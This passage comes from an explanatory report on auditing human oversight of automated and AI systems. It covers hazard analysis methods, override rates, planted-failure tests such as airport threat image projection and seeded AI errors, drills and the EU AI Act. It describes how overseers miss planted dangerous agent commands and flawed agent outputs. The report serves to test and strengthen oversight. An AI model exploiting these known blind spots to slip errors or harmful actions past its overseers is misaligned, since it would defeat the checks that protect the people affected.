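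**Step 4 is to explain how each one could happen.** In some scenarios, the helper gives the wrong permission, perhaps because glare hides the lights, other cars are driving past the bus, or the screen offers only "yes" and "no". In others, the helper answers correctly but the answer has no effect, for example because the connection drops. The cancelled alert at Kenwood belongs in this second group.

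Thomas and Leveson (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, recommend starting with a few broad scenarios, looking for solutions, and adding detail only where none is found. "The helper believes the signals are off when they are on" needs no more detail, because having the car stay stopped by default until the stop arms fold in would address it whatever the cause. For the mistimed permission, the company could make each answer expire after a few seconds or as soon as someone enters the car's path. Cars would then have to repeat some requests, which would take up helpers' time during a power cut.

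According to Leveson and Thomas, comparisons with older methods found that STPA identified all the same causes and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, so this evidence is encouraging but not independent. The results also depend on what the analysts include. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German analysis of a driverless vehicle, names remote operation as an important source of unsafe actions but excludes human errors and their causes to concentrate on the vehicle's surroundings. An auditor who received only that analysis would have to request one that covers human errors. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes one way to cover them, by adding a model of the operator that states the analysts' assumptions about what the person knows and intends.

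Some developers may have no hazard analysis to hand over. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that all the companies building the most advanced AI models had published safety frameworks, but none described in detail a structured way to find hazards.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. The analyst lists each component or step, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure. Teams commonly score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and detectability, where a 10 for detectability means that people would almost certainly not notice in time. They then multiply the scores:

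risk priority number = severity × frequency × detectability

The scores below are invented.

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car sends an unnecessary question | A few seconds' delay | 2 | 9 | 9 | 162 |
| Helper wrongly answers that a bus's signals are off | Car drives past pupils | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |
| No helper is free | Car blocks a junction | 6 | 3 | 3 | 54 |

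A team that worked down this list would deal with the unnecessary questions before the danger to children. The scores are only rankings, so a severity of 10 does not mean a failure is five times as bad as a 2, and multiplying the scores can put a frequent nuisance above a rare disaster. A simple remedy is to require action on every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its scores.

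Detectability deserves the closest look in an audit, because a team can overestimate human oversight when rating it. If the team assumes that a supervisor will notice the wrong answer about the bus and lowers the detectability rating from 8 to 2, the product drops from 160 to 40, although nothing about the car or the helper has changed. The auditor should request evidence for the 2, because Anthropic's testers caught few of the planted commands.

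FMEA is quick and produces a ranking, which suits equipment and well-defined procedures. It would probably not have found the ferry problem, because nothing broke. FMEA and STPA can be used together. Berger's *STPA Guide* covers both STPA and the risk priority number, using an autonomous work machine as the example.

### Putting a number on human error

Neither method gives the probability that a person will make a mistake. Human reliability analysis attempts to. The analyst divides a task into steps, assigns each a basic error rate, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress, fatigue or a poor display. In a simplified version with invented figures, a helper answers 1 in 100 clear questions wrongly. A poor picture multiplies the rate by five and time pressure doubles it:

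error probability = 0.01 × 5 × 2 = 10%

If each of the three figures could be half or twice the true value, the answer could be anywhere from about 1% to 80%. Having a second helper check the first makes the calculation harder, because both see the same poor picture. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, a method developed for nuclear power plants, gives a formula for such cases. If two people's errors are highly dependent and the first person has erred, the second errs with probability (1 + p)/2, where p is the second person's usual error rate. With p at 10%, both would be wrong in 5.5% of cases, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

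The basic rates are uncertain because rare cases produce few data, and analysts often have to borrow figures from other jobs. Leveson and Thomas object more fundamentally that combining failure probabilities in this way assumes that failures are random events with a stable pattern. They argue that this is not true of people or software. The prevalence effect supports their argument, because it means an error rate measured on common cases may be several times too low for rare ones.

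Leaving human error out of the calculation would still be a mistake, since that assumes people never fail. The method is most useful for comparing two designs under the same assumptions, because some of the errors then cancel out. An auditor should be much more sceptical of an absolute figure. The HSE allows a tenfold reduction in risk for its lower class of alarms, and a claim that a remote helper does better than this should rest on measurements of helpers doing that job.

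### What an override rate means

Once a system is running, auditors can replace some of these guesses with data from its logs. The most common measure is the *override rate*, the share of the system's decisions that overseers change. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that police officers in Spain followed the recommendations of VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases.

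A high rate of agreement has at least three explanations. The system may be good, the overseers may be inattentive, or they may be unable to disagree, as in some Polish job centres. Kasneci and Kasneci warn against conflating strong performance with ceremonial review. The override rate alone cannot distinguish them. If overseers never overturn a correct decision,

override rate = system's error rate × share of errors that overseers catch

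Two invented agencies, each making 100,000 decisions a year, can therefore have the same rate.

| | Good system, careful overseers | Poor system, inattentive overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the system | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that overseers catch | 90% | 9% |
| Overrides | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong decisions that stand | 100 | 9,100 |

A blind second review can distinguish the two agencies. The auditor draws a random sample of decisions that overseers approved and has another qualified person decide each case from the original evidence, without seeing the system's output or the overseer's verdict. A reviewer who sees the earlier verdicts may simply agree with them. In a sample of 1,000 approved decisions, the agency with careful overseers would have about one wrong decision and the other about 92.

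The second reviewer will also make mistakes. If they get 5% of cases wrong, they will disagree with about 51 approvals at the careful agency, nearly all of them correct, and with about 133 at the other agency. Someone therefore has to settle the disagreements, preferably with evidence that neither reviewer had, for example by phoning the claimant.

Even if a sample of 1,000 decisions contains no errors, the true error rate could still be about 0.3%, because a system with that rate would produce an error-free sample roughly 5% of the time ((1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05). At the benefits agency, that rate would mean 30,000 wrong decisions a year out of 10 million. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, which helps if the system's confidence scores reflect its uncertainty. Auditors need planted test cases for failures too rare to sample.

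### Times, alerts and near misses

Kasneci and Kasneci also suggest recording review times, escalations and near misses. They call their indicators illustrative and not universally validated, and each can mislead in a different way.

A very short review time, such as four seconds for a 20-page file, is strong evidence of a problem. A long one proves little, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Auditors should compare review times with the targets that managers set. According to the EDPS, many employees in Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, processed debt notices without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

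An unanswered alert is direct evidence that human intervention failed. For answered alerts, the slowest replies matter more than the average, since a fleet can average a few seconds and still leave some cars waiting for half an hour during a power cut. Response times also don't show whether the response worked. Kenwood High School would have looked excellent on a dashboard of response times because a false alarm there was cancelled within two minutes.

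Near misses are the hardest to interpret, because a rising count can mean more danger or more honest reporting. A large operation that reports none for a year probably has a reporting problem. An auditor can check whether near misses are being reported by looking in the records for a few known disturbances, such as a recent network failure.

All these measures depend on the logs being complete. The examples Gaube and colleagues give include late entries, data that nobody can trace from one system to another, and insulin records that omit exercise or illness. A practical check is to reconstruct one past intervention from the logs alone, including what the system produced, what the overseer saw, what they did and what changed as a result. NATS's basic log would have failed this check in 2023 because it did not identify the flight plan.

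### Are checklists good enough?

An auditor could reduce all of this to a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of possible items, based on the EU's AI Act. One is that the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs", and another is that there is a stop button.

Their main worry is that an organisation could satisfy every item without its overseers being able to prevent harm. Uber, for example, could have ticked the boxes for training and a means of stopping the car. Psychological requirements are especially hard to check, because a signed training form does not show that someone resists overtrust. The list could also keep growing, since one can always add items about skills, shift lengths or working conditions. Where standards are vague, an organisation can justify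 almost any arrangement after the event as the best possible one.

The alternative is to test whether overseers detect and correct errors. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that this is expensive and requires specialists in experiments with people. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat a test when software or staff change. They worry that small businesses without a compliance department will struggle even to know whether they comply.

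Checklists are therefore attractive because they are inexpensive, and their results are also easy to compare. A regulator that puts the same 40 questions to 200 organisations can see which of them have no substitute for an absent overseer. Two hundred experiments with different tasks and staff would be much harder to compare. Checklists are also good at finding omissions. A single question about emergency contacts would have exposed the gap in NATS's instructions for reaching its suppliers.

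Better questions would remove some of the weaknesses. "Is there a stop button?" could become "When did someone last use the stop button, and how long did the system take to stop?" The answer is a date and a duration, which an auditor can check against the logs and compare across organisations.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. That would save money, but it would miss organisations whose paperwork is clear but whose overseers are ineffective. It would be safer to base the decision to test on the possible harm. Every organisation would complete the checklist, and any that relies on a person to prevent death, serious injury or the loss of someone's income would also have to test that person's performance, however good its documents look.

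## Testing overseers with planted failures and drills

Logs don't record misses that nobody notices, and a random sample of 1,000 decisions would almost certainly include none of the benefits agency's 30 misses a year. An auditor could wait for appeals and accidents to reveal misses, or plant test cases and count how many the overseers catch.

Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar operators and factory inspectors. Airports now use software to do this on a large scale when screening luggage, and their records are the best evidence on how such tests work.

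### Planted weapons in airport X-rays

Airport security officers, called screeners, search X-ray images of luggage for guns, knives and bombs. Real bombs are so rare that an airport cannot judge its screeners by how many they find. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, software that inserts stored images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), describe how it worked at one European airport:

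1. The airport kept two libraries of about 1,000 images each, which showed every weapon from four angles.
2. The software picked bags at random, aiming for 2.9% of them, and merged a weapon into each X-ray at a random position.
3. A screener who suspected something pressed a button, and the software immediately showed whether it had planted an image.
4. If it had, the screener checked the bag again without the planted weapon, since the bag could also contain a real one. If it had not, staff inspected the bag.
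5. The software recorded a hit or a miss under the screener's personal login.

Screeners know that the software tests them, but not when. The EU's aviation security rules, which the UK kept after Brexit, forbid any sign that a planted image is coming or on the screen until the feedback message appears (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, 2015). Screeners also get a message when they miss a planted image. The system must store each person's results for at least 12 months. Some systems show an X-ray of a whole prepared bag instead of adding a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. This looks more realistic but works only where screeners cannot see the luggage itself.

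The score is the *hit rate*, the share of planted images that a screener detects. At many airports, screeners who score below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before returning to work. Regular practice on a computer greatly improves detection.

### What the scores are worth

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years. They first calculated the scores' *reliability*, the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences in performance and not luck with easy or hard images. Reliability rises with the number of images:

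new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the existing test and k is how many times longer the new one is. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.9, which is ideal when a score has consequences for an individual, took 357 images.

By the last half-year, reaching the same two levels of reliability took 189 and 728 images, and no screener saw 728. Even for a reliability of 0.8, the minimum the researchers recommend for decisions about individuals, 82% of screeners had seen too few images. The average hit rate had risen to around 90%, which left little difference between screeners to measure. The screeners may have improved or learned to recognise the images. The remedy is to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

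The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of them in 1,184 tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had odds of passing a covert test that were higher by nearly half, which would turn a 79% chance into about 85%. Planted-image scores can therefore show which screeners are better, but they overstate how well screeners do overall. If screeners miss 10% of planted weapons and 21% of real ones, an airport that relies on the planted score will expect about half as many misses as it has.

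Planted images are often easy to spot because they look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through solid objects, such as the heel of a shoe. Others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners judged 65% of the images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a bag, so planting more weapons in bags would make the tests more realistic.

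However, visible flaws probably explain only part of the gap. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other screeners searched the same images and found weapons more easily when they lay at an odd angle to everything around them. Without these weapons, the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Smugglers presumably also hide items better than software that places them at random. Testers in other fields can check their planted cases as the US aviation regulator planned to do in 2000. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) proposed comparing screeners' hits, misses and false alarms on planted images with those on real threat items.

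A hit rate also doesn't measure false alarms. A screener who pressed the button for every bag would score 100%. The system that Buser and colleagues studied could not distinguish false alarms from justified searches, such as those for bottles over the liquid limit. A test of overseers should include cases without failures as well as planted failures, and score both.

### Planted errors in the work of AI systems

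Researchers have begun to test the people who check AI outputs in the same way. Anthropic's experiment, in which testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, used one planted case per person. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. About a quarter of their judgments (312 of 1,272) concerned ratings with a planted error. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of the false positives but only 40% of the false negatives, which suggests that they found it harder to notice what the AI had overlooked.

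These experts met errors far more often than most overseers would. If 1% of the ratings had been wrong and the experts had behaved the same way, 10,000 ratings would have contained 100 errors. The experts would have caught 44 of them and objected to 990 correct ratings, which is more than 22 false alarms for each error they caught. They might well have caught fewer with errors that rare.

They also often failed to act on what they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error, only four percentage points more than the 17% in cases without one. A test that measured only whether they spotted errors would have greatly overstated their usefulness. The seminar report edited by Langer and colleagues accordingly lists both detecting wrong outputs and overriding them as measures of effective oversight.

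Better displays may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. They first watched 12 employees of a large technology firm work with the agent's existing display, a long list of steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and the person and the agent together got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts.

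The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another 12 people. These participants found errors faster than with the old display (g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong answer than with the old display (g = 0.85). A moderate gain in accuracy could easily have gone undetected with only 12 people. But a company that measured only speed and confidence would have concluded that the new display improved oversight.

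The order of the cases matters too. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These small samples suggest that people check carefully for only a short time after a failure. A tester who plants several cases close together will therefore mostly measure how alert people are just after a failure.

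*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) offers a good design for finding out whether AI assistance causes mistakes. Participants reported illegal online posts under the law they thought each one broke. Those with AI assistance got one correct suggestion and one planted error, in varying order, while a comparison group had no AI. If people with a wrong suggestion do worse than people with none, the AI has misled them. Each planted error suggested a law that nearly fitted, one that was too broad, or one that was irrelevant. Varying the errors this way can show whether overseers catch only the irrelevant suggestions, which are the easiest to spot.

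A test of overseers has to reproduce their real workload. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave subject experts 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 exam answers, which left less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to re-grade every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. With a whole afternoon, they might have caught far more errors, but that result would not have applied to an overseer with 20 minutes.

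### Handovers, stops and recoveries

Planted cases suit overseers who judge a stream of similar items. When a person has to take over a machine, the tester also needs to know how fast they can do it. A driving or control-room simulator allows this without risk to anyone:

1. The overseer monitors a normal run long enough to get used to nothing happening.
2. The tester triggers a failure without warning, with or without an alert.
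3. The simulator records when the overseer looks at the problem, when they first touch the controls, and when they complete the right action.
4. The tester repeats this with other overseers and shorter time budgets until some of them fail.

A drill has to be a surprise to test whether operators are paying attention. Uber's training with dummies could show that its operators knew how to brake for a jaywalker, but not whether they would be watching the road on their seventy-fourth trip along the same route. A person can be surprised only once or twice in a session. In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated cars and found that drivers who had already taken over once in the same experiment did so faster. The first takeover is therefore the best guide to a real one, so a tester needs many people, not just many trials.

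Some overseers may respond too late even when the average response time is within the limit. Suppose overseers take five seconds on average, with a standard deviation of two seconds, and have ten seconds to respond. If response times followed a normal distribution, 0.6% of responses would be late. But response times usually have a long tail of slow responses. Under a lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, 2.3% would be late. The tester should count late responses directly and treat each one as a miss.

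A simulator can test a whole team as well as individual helpers. Waymo could replay the requests from the San Francisco power cut to the helpers on an ordinary shift, and measure how long the queue got and which cars they helped first. Testing helpers individually would not show this, because each one could answer quickly and correctly while hundreds of cars waited.

Drills test equipment, contact lists and permissions as well as people. In a stop drill, the tester tells the person on duty, without notice, to halt the system, and times how long it takes to find the control, get permission and bring the system to its safe state. In a recovery drill, staff restore the service, for example by rebuilding a database from its backup on a separate machine. PocketOS would have learned from such a drill that the newest backup it could find was three months old. At NATS, engineers could have practised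 on a copy of the system in which one flight plan kept stopping the software. They might have discovered that the basic log did not identify the plan, and that nobody knew when to call the manufacturer.

Software companies go further and break parts of their live systems on purpose, which engineers call *fault injection* or chaos engineering. The best-known tool is Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen servers in the live service. Engineers first choose a measure of normal operation, such as the number of videos that start successfully each second, and predict that it will stay steady. They then introduce a fault that affects a small share of users, and stop the experiment if the measure falls below a preset limit. Most of these experiments test whether the software recovers by itself. To test people, engineers can disable automatic repair and see whether the alert reaches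 someone who fixes the fault.

Netflix runs Chaos Monkey during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. This is sensible for testing software, but it does not show how staff would respond at night or on a holiday. NATS's engineers were on call at home when its software failed on a bank holiday. A company could start with drills during the day and, once those go well, run some when it has the fewest staff.

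### How many cases are enough

Suppose overseers catch all n planted cases. As with the error-free sample of 1,000 decisions, the 95% upper limit on their miss rate p is the rate at which such a result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Thirty cases without a miss show only that the miss rate is probably below 10%. To show that it is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 cases without a miss, or more cases if there are any misses.

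| Misses | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | about 1,050 |

If the benefits agency plants 200 wrong decisions and its overseers miss five, the observed miss rate is 2.5%, but the upper limit on the true rate is 10.5/200, or about 5.3%. With 100 real rare cases a year, the agency should expect two or three misses and cannot rule out five. It should also decide in advance how many cases to plant, because a team that keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough will pass too easily.

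The formula assumes that each case is a fresh trial, which is rarely true when the same people handle many of them. An overseer who does not understand one kind of error will miss it every time. Statisticians allow for this with an *effective* number of cases:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

Here m is the number of cases per person and c is the correlation between results from the same person. If ten overseers handle 30 cases each and c is 0.1 (an invented value), the 300 cases are equivalent to about 77 independent cases. A perfect score would then show a miss rate below about 4%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent cases would show. Testing 100 overseers on three cases each would be equivalent to 250 independent cases.

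An overall result can also hide a weakness in catching one type of failure. Suppose 290 of the 300 planted cases are claims with a missing document and ten are claims with conflicting income records. Even if the overseers catch all 300, ten cases are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as 26% for conflicting records. The agency needs enough cases of each type of failure that could do serious harm, and a separate result for each type.

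One team's result does not apply to another. Results from a day shift with a supervisor in the room are weak evidence of how a night shift with half the staff would perform, and a result from before a software update may not hold afterwards if the new version makes different mistakes. A pooled score of 95% could mean that every team catches 95% of planted failures, or that nine teams catch all of them and the tenth catches half.

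### When the test changes the work

Planting failures makes failures more common, and people find common things more easily. Of the 100,000 flags that the agency's overseers check each year, about 1 in 1,000 is a real problem. Adding 300 planted cases raises this to about 4 in 1,000, so the overseers may perform better during the test than usual. Planting only ten cases a year would barely change the frequency, but the agency would need 30 years to reach 300.

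*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much planted targets help people find rare real ones. Students searched screens full of letters for the targets. They did one part of the search, either the first or the last, without planted targets, and the rest with extra targets scattered among the real trials. In one experiment with 32 students, planting raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant increase in false alarms.

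Planting cases can lower overseers' miss rate, which biases an audit but benefits the employer. The simplest way to address the bias and keep the benefit is to plant cases permanently, as airports do. The audit then measures normal working conditions, and overseers get regular feedback they would otherwise lack. An agency that plants cases for a month before an inspection and then stops should expect its miss rate to rise again.

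However, when Becker and colleagues had students look for two kinds of target but planted only one, detection of the other kind did not improve. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested the reason, as students looked first at letters that resembled the target the researchers had planted most often. Letters on a screen are much simpler than weapons or benefit claims, and people may generalise more between, say, guns and knives. Still, an overseer who sees the same few planted failures every week may learn to look for little else.

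Testers can plant only what they can imagine. NATS tested its software on more than 400,000 flight plans, and none had the combination of waypoints that stopped it. There are several ways to widen the range:

- Take cases from near misses and from accidents at other organisations.
- Turn each unsafe action in the hazard analysis into a planted case.
- Pay outsiders who did not design the system to invent failures.
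- Keep some types of failure out of all training and feedback, and use them only for the occasional test.

The last of these is the closest to a real rare failure, because overseers cannot have practised it. They will probably score lower on it than on the others, but that score is a better guide to how they would handle a surprise. Such a test can't cover a failure that nobody has thought of, so the agency still needs blind reviews of real decisions.

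### Harm and secrecy

A planted failure can cause the accident it imitates. If a Waymo helper saw a false picture of an empty road while a real car waited for the answer, the car might drive past a school bus. The tester should use recorded scenes and make sure that the answer cannot reach any car. An approval prompt with a planted command is safe if the software behind it runs nothing, whichever button the user presses. At the benefits agency, a fictional claim must never lead to a payment or to a letter to someone with the same name, and the staff running the test need a list of planted cases so they can withdraw them at any time.

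Testers have to be careful with school gun alerts. To find out whether a cancellation reaches everyone, a district could send out a false alert, cancel it, and see whether anyone calls the police. At Kenwood, someone called the police after an alert had been cancelled, and officers reportedly pointed guns at a teenager. The police dispatcher and the precinct would therefore have to know about the drill, and the alert should show an empty corridor and no identifiable student. Warning the dispatcher makes the drill less realistic, because it no longer tests the dispatcher's own decision. The district could test that separately in a training-room exercise.

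Frequent tests can also lead people to dismiss real failures. Nearly every weapon a screener sees in an X-ray is an image planted by software. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who presses the button and learns that the software planted nothing may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Procedures have to guard against this mistake, as they did at the airport, where staff had to inspect any such bag. Covert tests with real objects also help, because they remind screeners that not every threat comes from the software. In any drill, staff should treat the failure as real until the tester tells them otherwise.

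Overseers may object to secret tests, and they have good reasons. A hidden test can feel like a trap, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. If screeners' scores have a standard deviation of six percentage points (an invented figure) and a reliability of 0.7, the standard error of one person's score is

6 × √(1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 points

A screener who scores 80% could then have a true hit rate from about 74% to 86%. An employer that disciplines everyone below 82% would punish some good screeners because they were shown hard images. Riz à Porta and colleagues add that screeners would take the scores more seriously if fewer of the images looked artificial.

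The airport arrangement is a reasonable compromise. Staff know that tests take place, what the software records and what follows from a low score, but not which cases are planted. Before the first test, an employer could agree with staff representatives on who may see individual results, and use the early rounds only to fix the screens, the workload and the training. Full secrecy, as in Anthropic's study, gives a cleaner first measurement but is hard to repeat because colleagues talk. Overseers who expect punishment also have a reason to hide their real mistakes, and the employer would then lose the near-miss reports it needs for its next set of planted cases.

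## What laws and standards require before a system is used

EU aviation rules set out in detail how airports insert images of weapons into the X-ray scans their screeners check. Laws on other automated systems are rarely as detailed. Most require an organisation to arrange human oversight before it uses a system, but let it decide how many failures its overseers should catch and how quickly they should act.

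The broadest of these laws is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Its oversight duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI used for sensitive tasks, such as recruitment or deciding on public benefits, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products. The Act divides these duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The benefits agency in the opening example would be the deployer if it bought its software, and both provider and deployer if it wrote the software itself.

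The Act covers only software that infers from its input how to produce an output, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. Benefits software that only applies fixed rules written by people would probably fall outside the Act, even if it made the same mistakes.

### Article 14: what overseers must be able to do

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 left the article unchanged.

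The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a stop control. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review of certain claims. The provider must identify both kinds before the system goes on the market, so a company selling to 200 agencies has to do this before it knows how any of them staffs its offices.

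The people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance.
2. Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
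5. Intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

None of the five requirements covers how much time a person has to intervene. Uber's test car in Tempe would have met the last two because the operator could take control whenever she wanted, even though its alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. A regulator could still object that nobody could oversee such a car "effectively", but would have to establish what "effectively" requires.

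The Act also leaves the choice of safe state to the provider. At the benefits agency, a stop button that halted every payment would harm the families who depend on the money. It would be better to stop new decisions and let existing payments continue.

Article 14 specifies a number of human reviewers only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces in camera footage. The deployer must not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception is hard to justify on grounds of harm, since a false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation.

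### Planning before use and reporting afterwards

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to identify foreseeable risks, including those from *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose that is likely given ordinary human behaviour. Providers must first remove or reduce risks through design, then add controls for those that remain. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training, and test the system against metrics and probability thresholds they set in advance.

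These thresholds apply to the system, not to its overseers. But the risk that overseers will approve outputs without reading them is very predictable. A provider that relies on overseers to catch errors should therefore include in its assessment the share of errors they are likely to miss, although Article 9 does not explicitly require this.

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers their own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may pose a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. The article otherwise leaves them free to organise their own staff and resources, so it sets no minimum number of overseers.

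Requiring overseers to have "authority" would help an adviser in a Polish job centre whose manager prohibited overrides, but it would help less if nobody checked that the requirement was met. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams often point to an organisational chart and assume this proves they have human oversight.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an intervention plan for one intended use. It requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment covers the intended use, the people affected, the risks, the oversight measures, and what the deployer will do if a risk materialises. A private employer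 that uses AI to rank job applicants does not have to carry out this assessment.

According to the law firm Jones Walker, a deployer must immediately inform the provider of a serious incident, and the provider must report it to the authorities within two to 15 days, depending on the incident's type and severity. Draft guidance summarised by another firm, Freshfields, makes the deployer responsible for reporting if the provider does not respond within 24 hours. A serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so providers do not have to report most near misses. An error like the one in Austin, where a car illegally passed a school bus but hit nobody, would probably not count as a serious incident.

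### Later dates and old systems

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Some of the examples in this table come from the National Law Review.

| Date | Systems covered |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | AI for uses that the Act lists, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure |
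| 2 August 2028 | AI in products that already come under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in machinery, through new requirements in the EU's separate machinery law |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of such a system, including those sold later. A company could buy recruitment software in 2029 that first went on sale in November 2027, and neither the company nor the provider would have these duties. The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid significant design changes, including those that would make oversight easier.

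The duty to report incidents formally started on 2 August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems start on the later dates, so the duty probably has little effect before then.

Driverless cars come under EU vehicle law, one of the areas where the AI Act mostly does not apply directly. Article 14 would therefore not directly bind a robotaxi company in Paris, even though driverless cars are among the best-known examples of systems that need human help. Lawmakers are supposed to add equivalent requirements to the vehicle rules later.

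An organisation cannot avoid the Act just by adding an overseer. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under draft guidelines from May 2026, human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) deals only with classification, and separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements are to follow.

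### A law against automation bias

The second item in Article 14's list is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It is the only cognitive bias the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, the Act is the first EU law to name one.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the EU AI Act assigns responsibility for automation bias badly. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also cause the bias. Article 14 requires only providers to raise awareness of it. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read the same duty for deployers into Article 26, because overseers can hardly be competent without knowing about the bias. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

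Making people aware of automation bias may also achieve very little. A provider could put a warning on the login screen and consider the duty fulfilled, but in experiments that Green cites, people still trusted automated systems too much after being explicitly told to check them. Laux and Ruschemeier want courts to require measures that reduce the bias, on the grounds that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

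Proving a violation would be difficult. One wrongly approved decision is not enough to show bias, because people make mistakes for many reasons. Showing bias requires evidence from many decisions or an experiment, which is expensive to run after the event. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the times at which an overseer approved each decision.

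Sometimes it isn't clear which decision was right. In one example, a provider sets a fairness threshold for choosing job applicants to interview, which requires each group's interview rate to be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. An employer then invites three of ten women and four of ten men.

women's rate / men's rate = 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%

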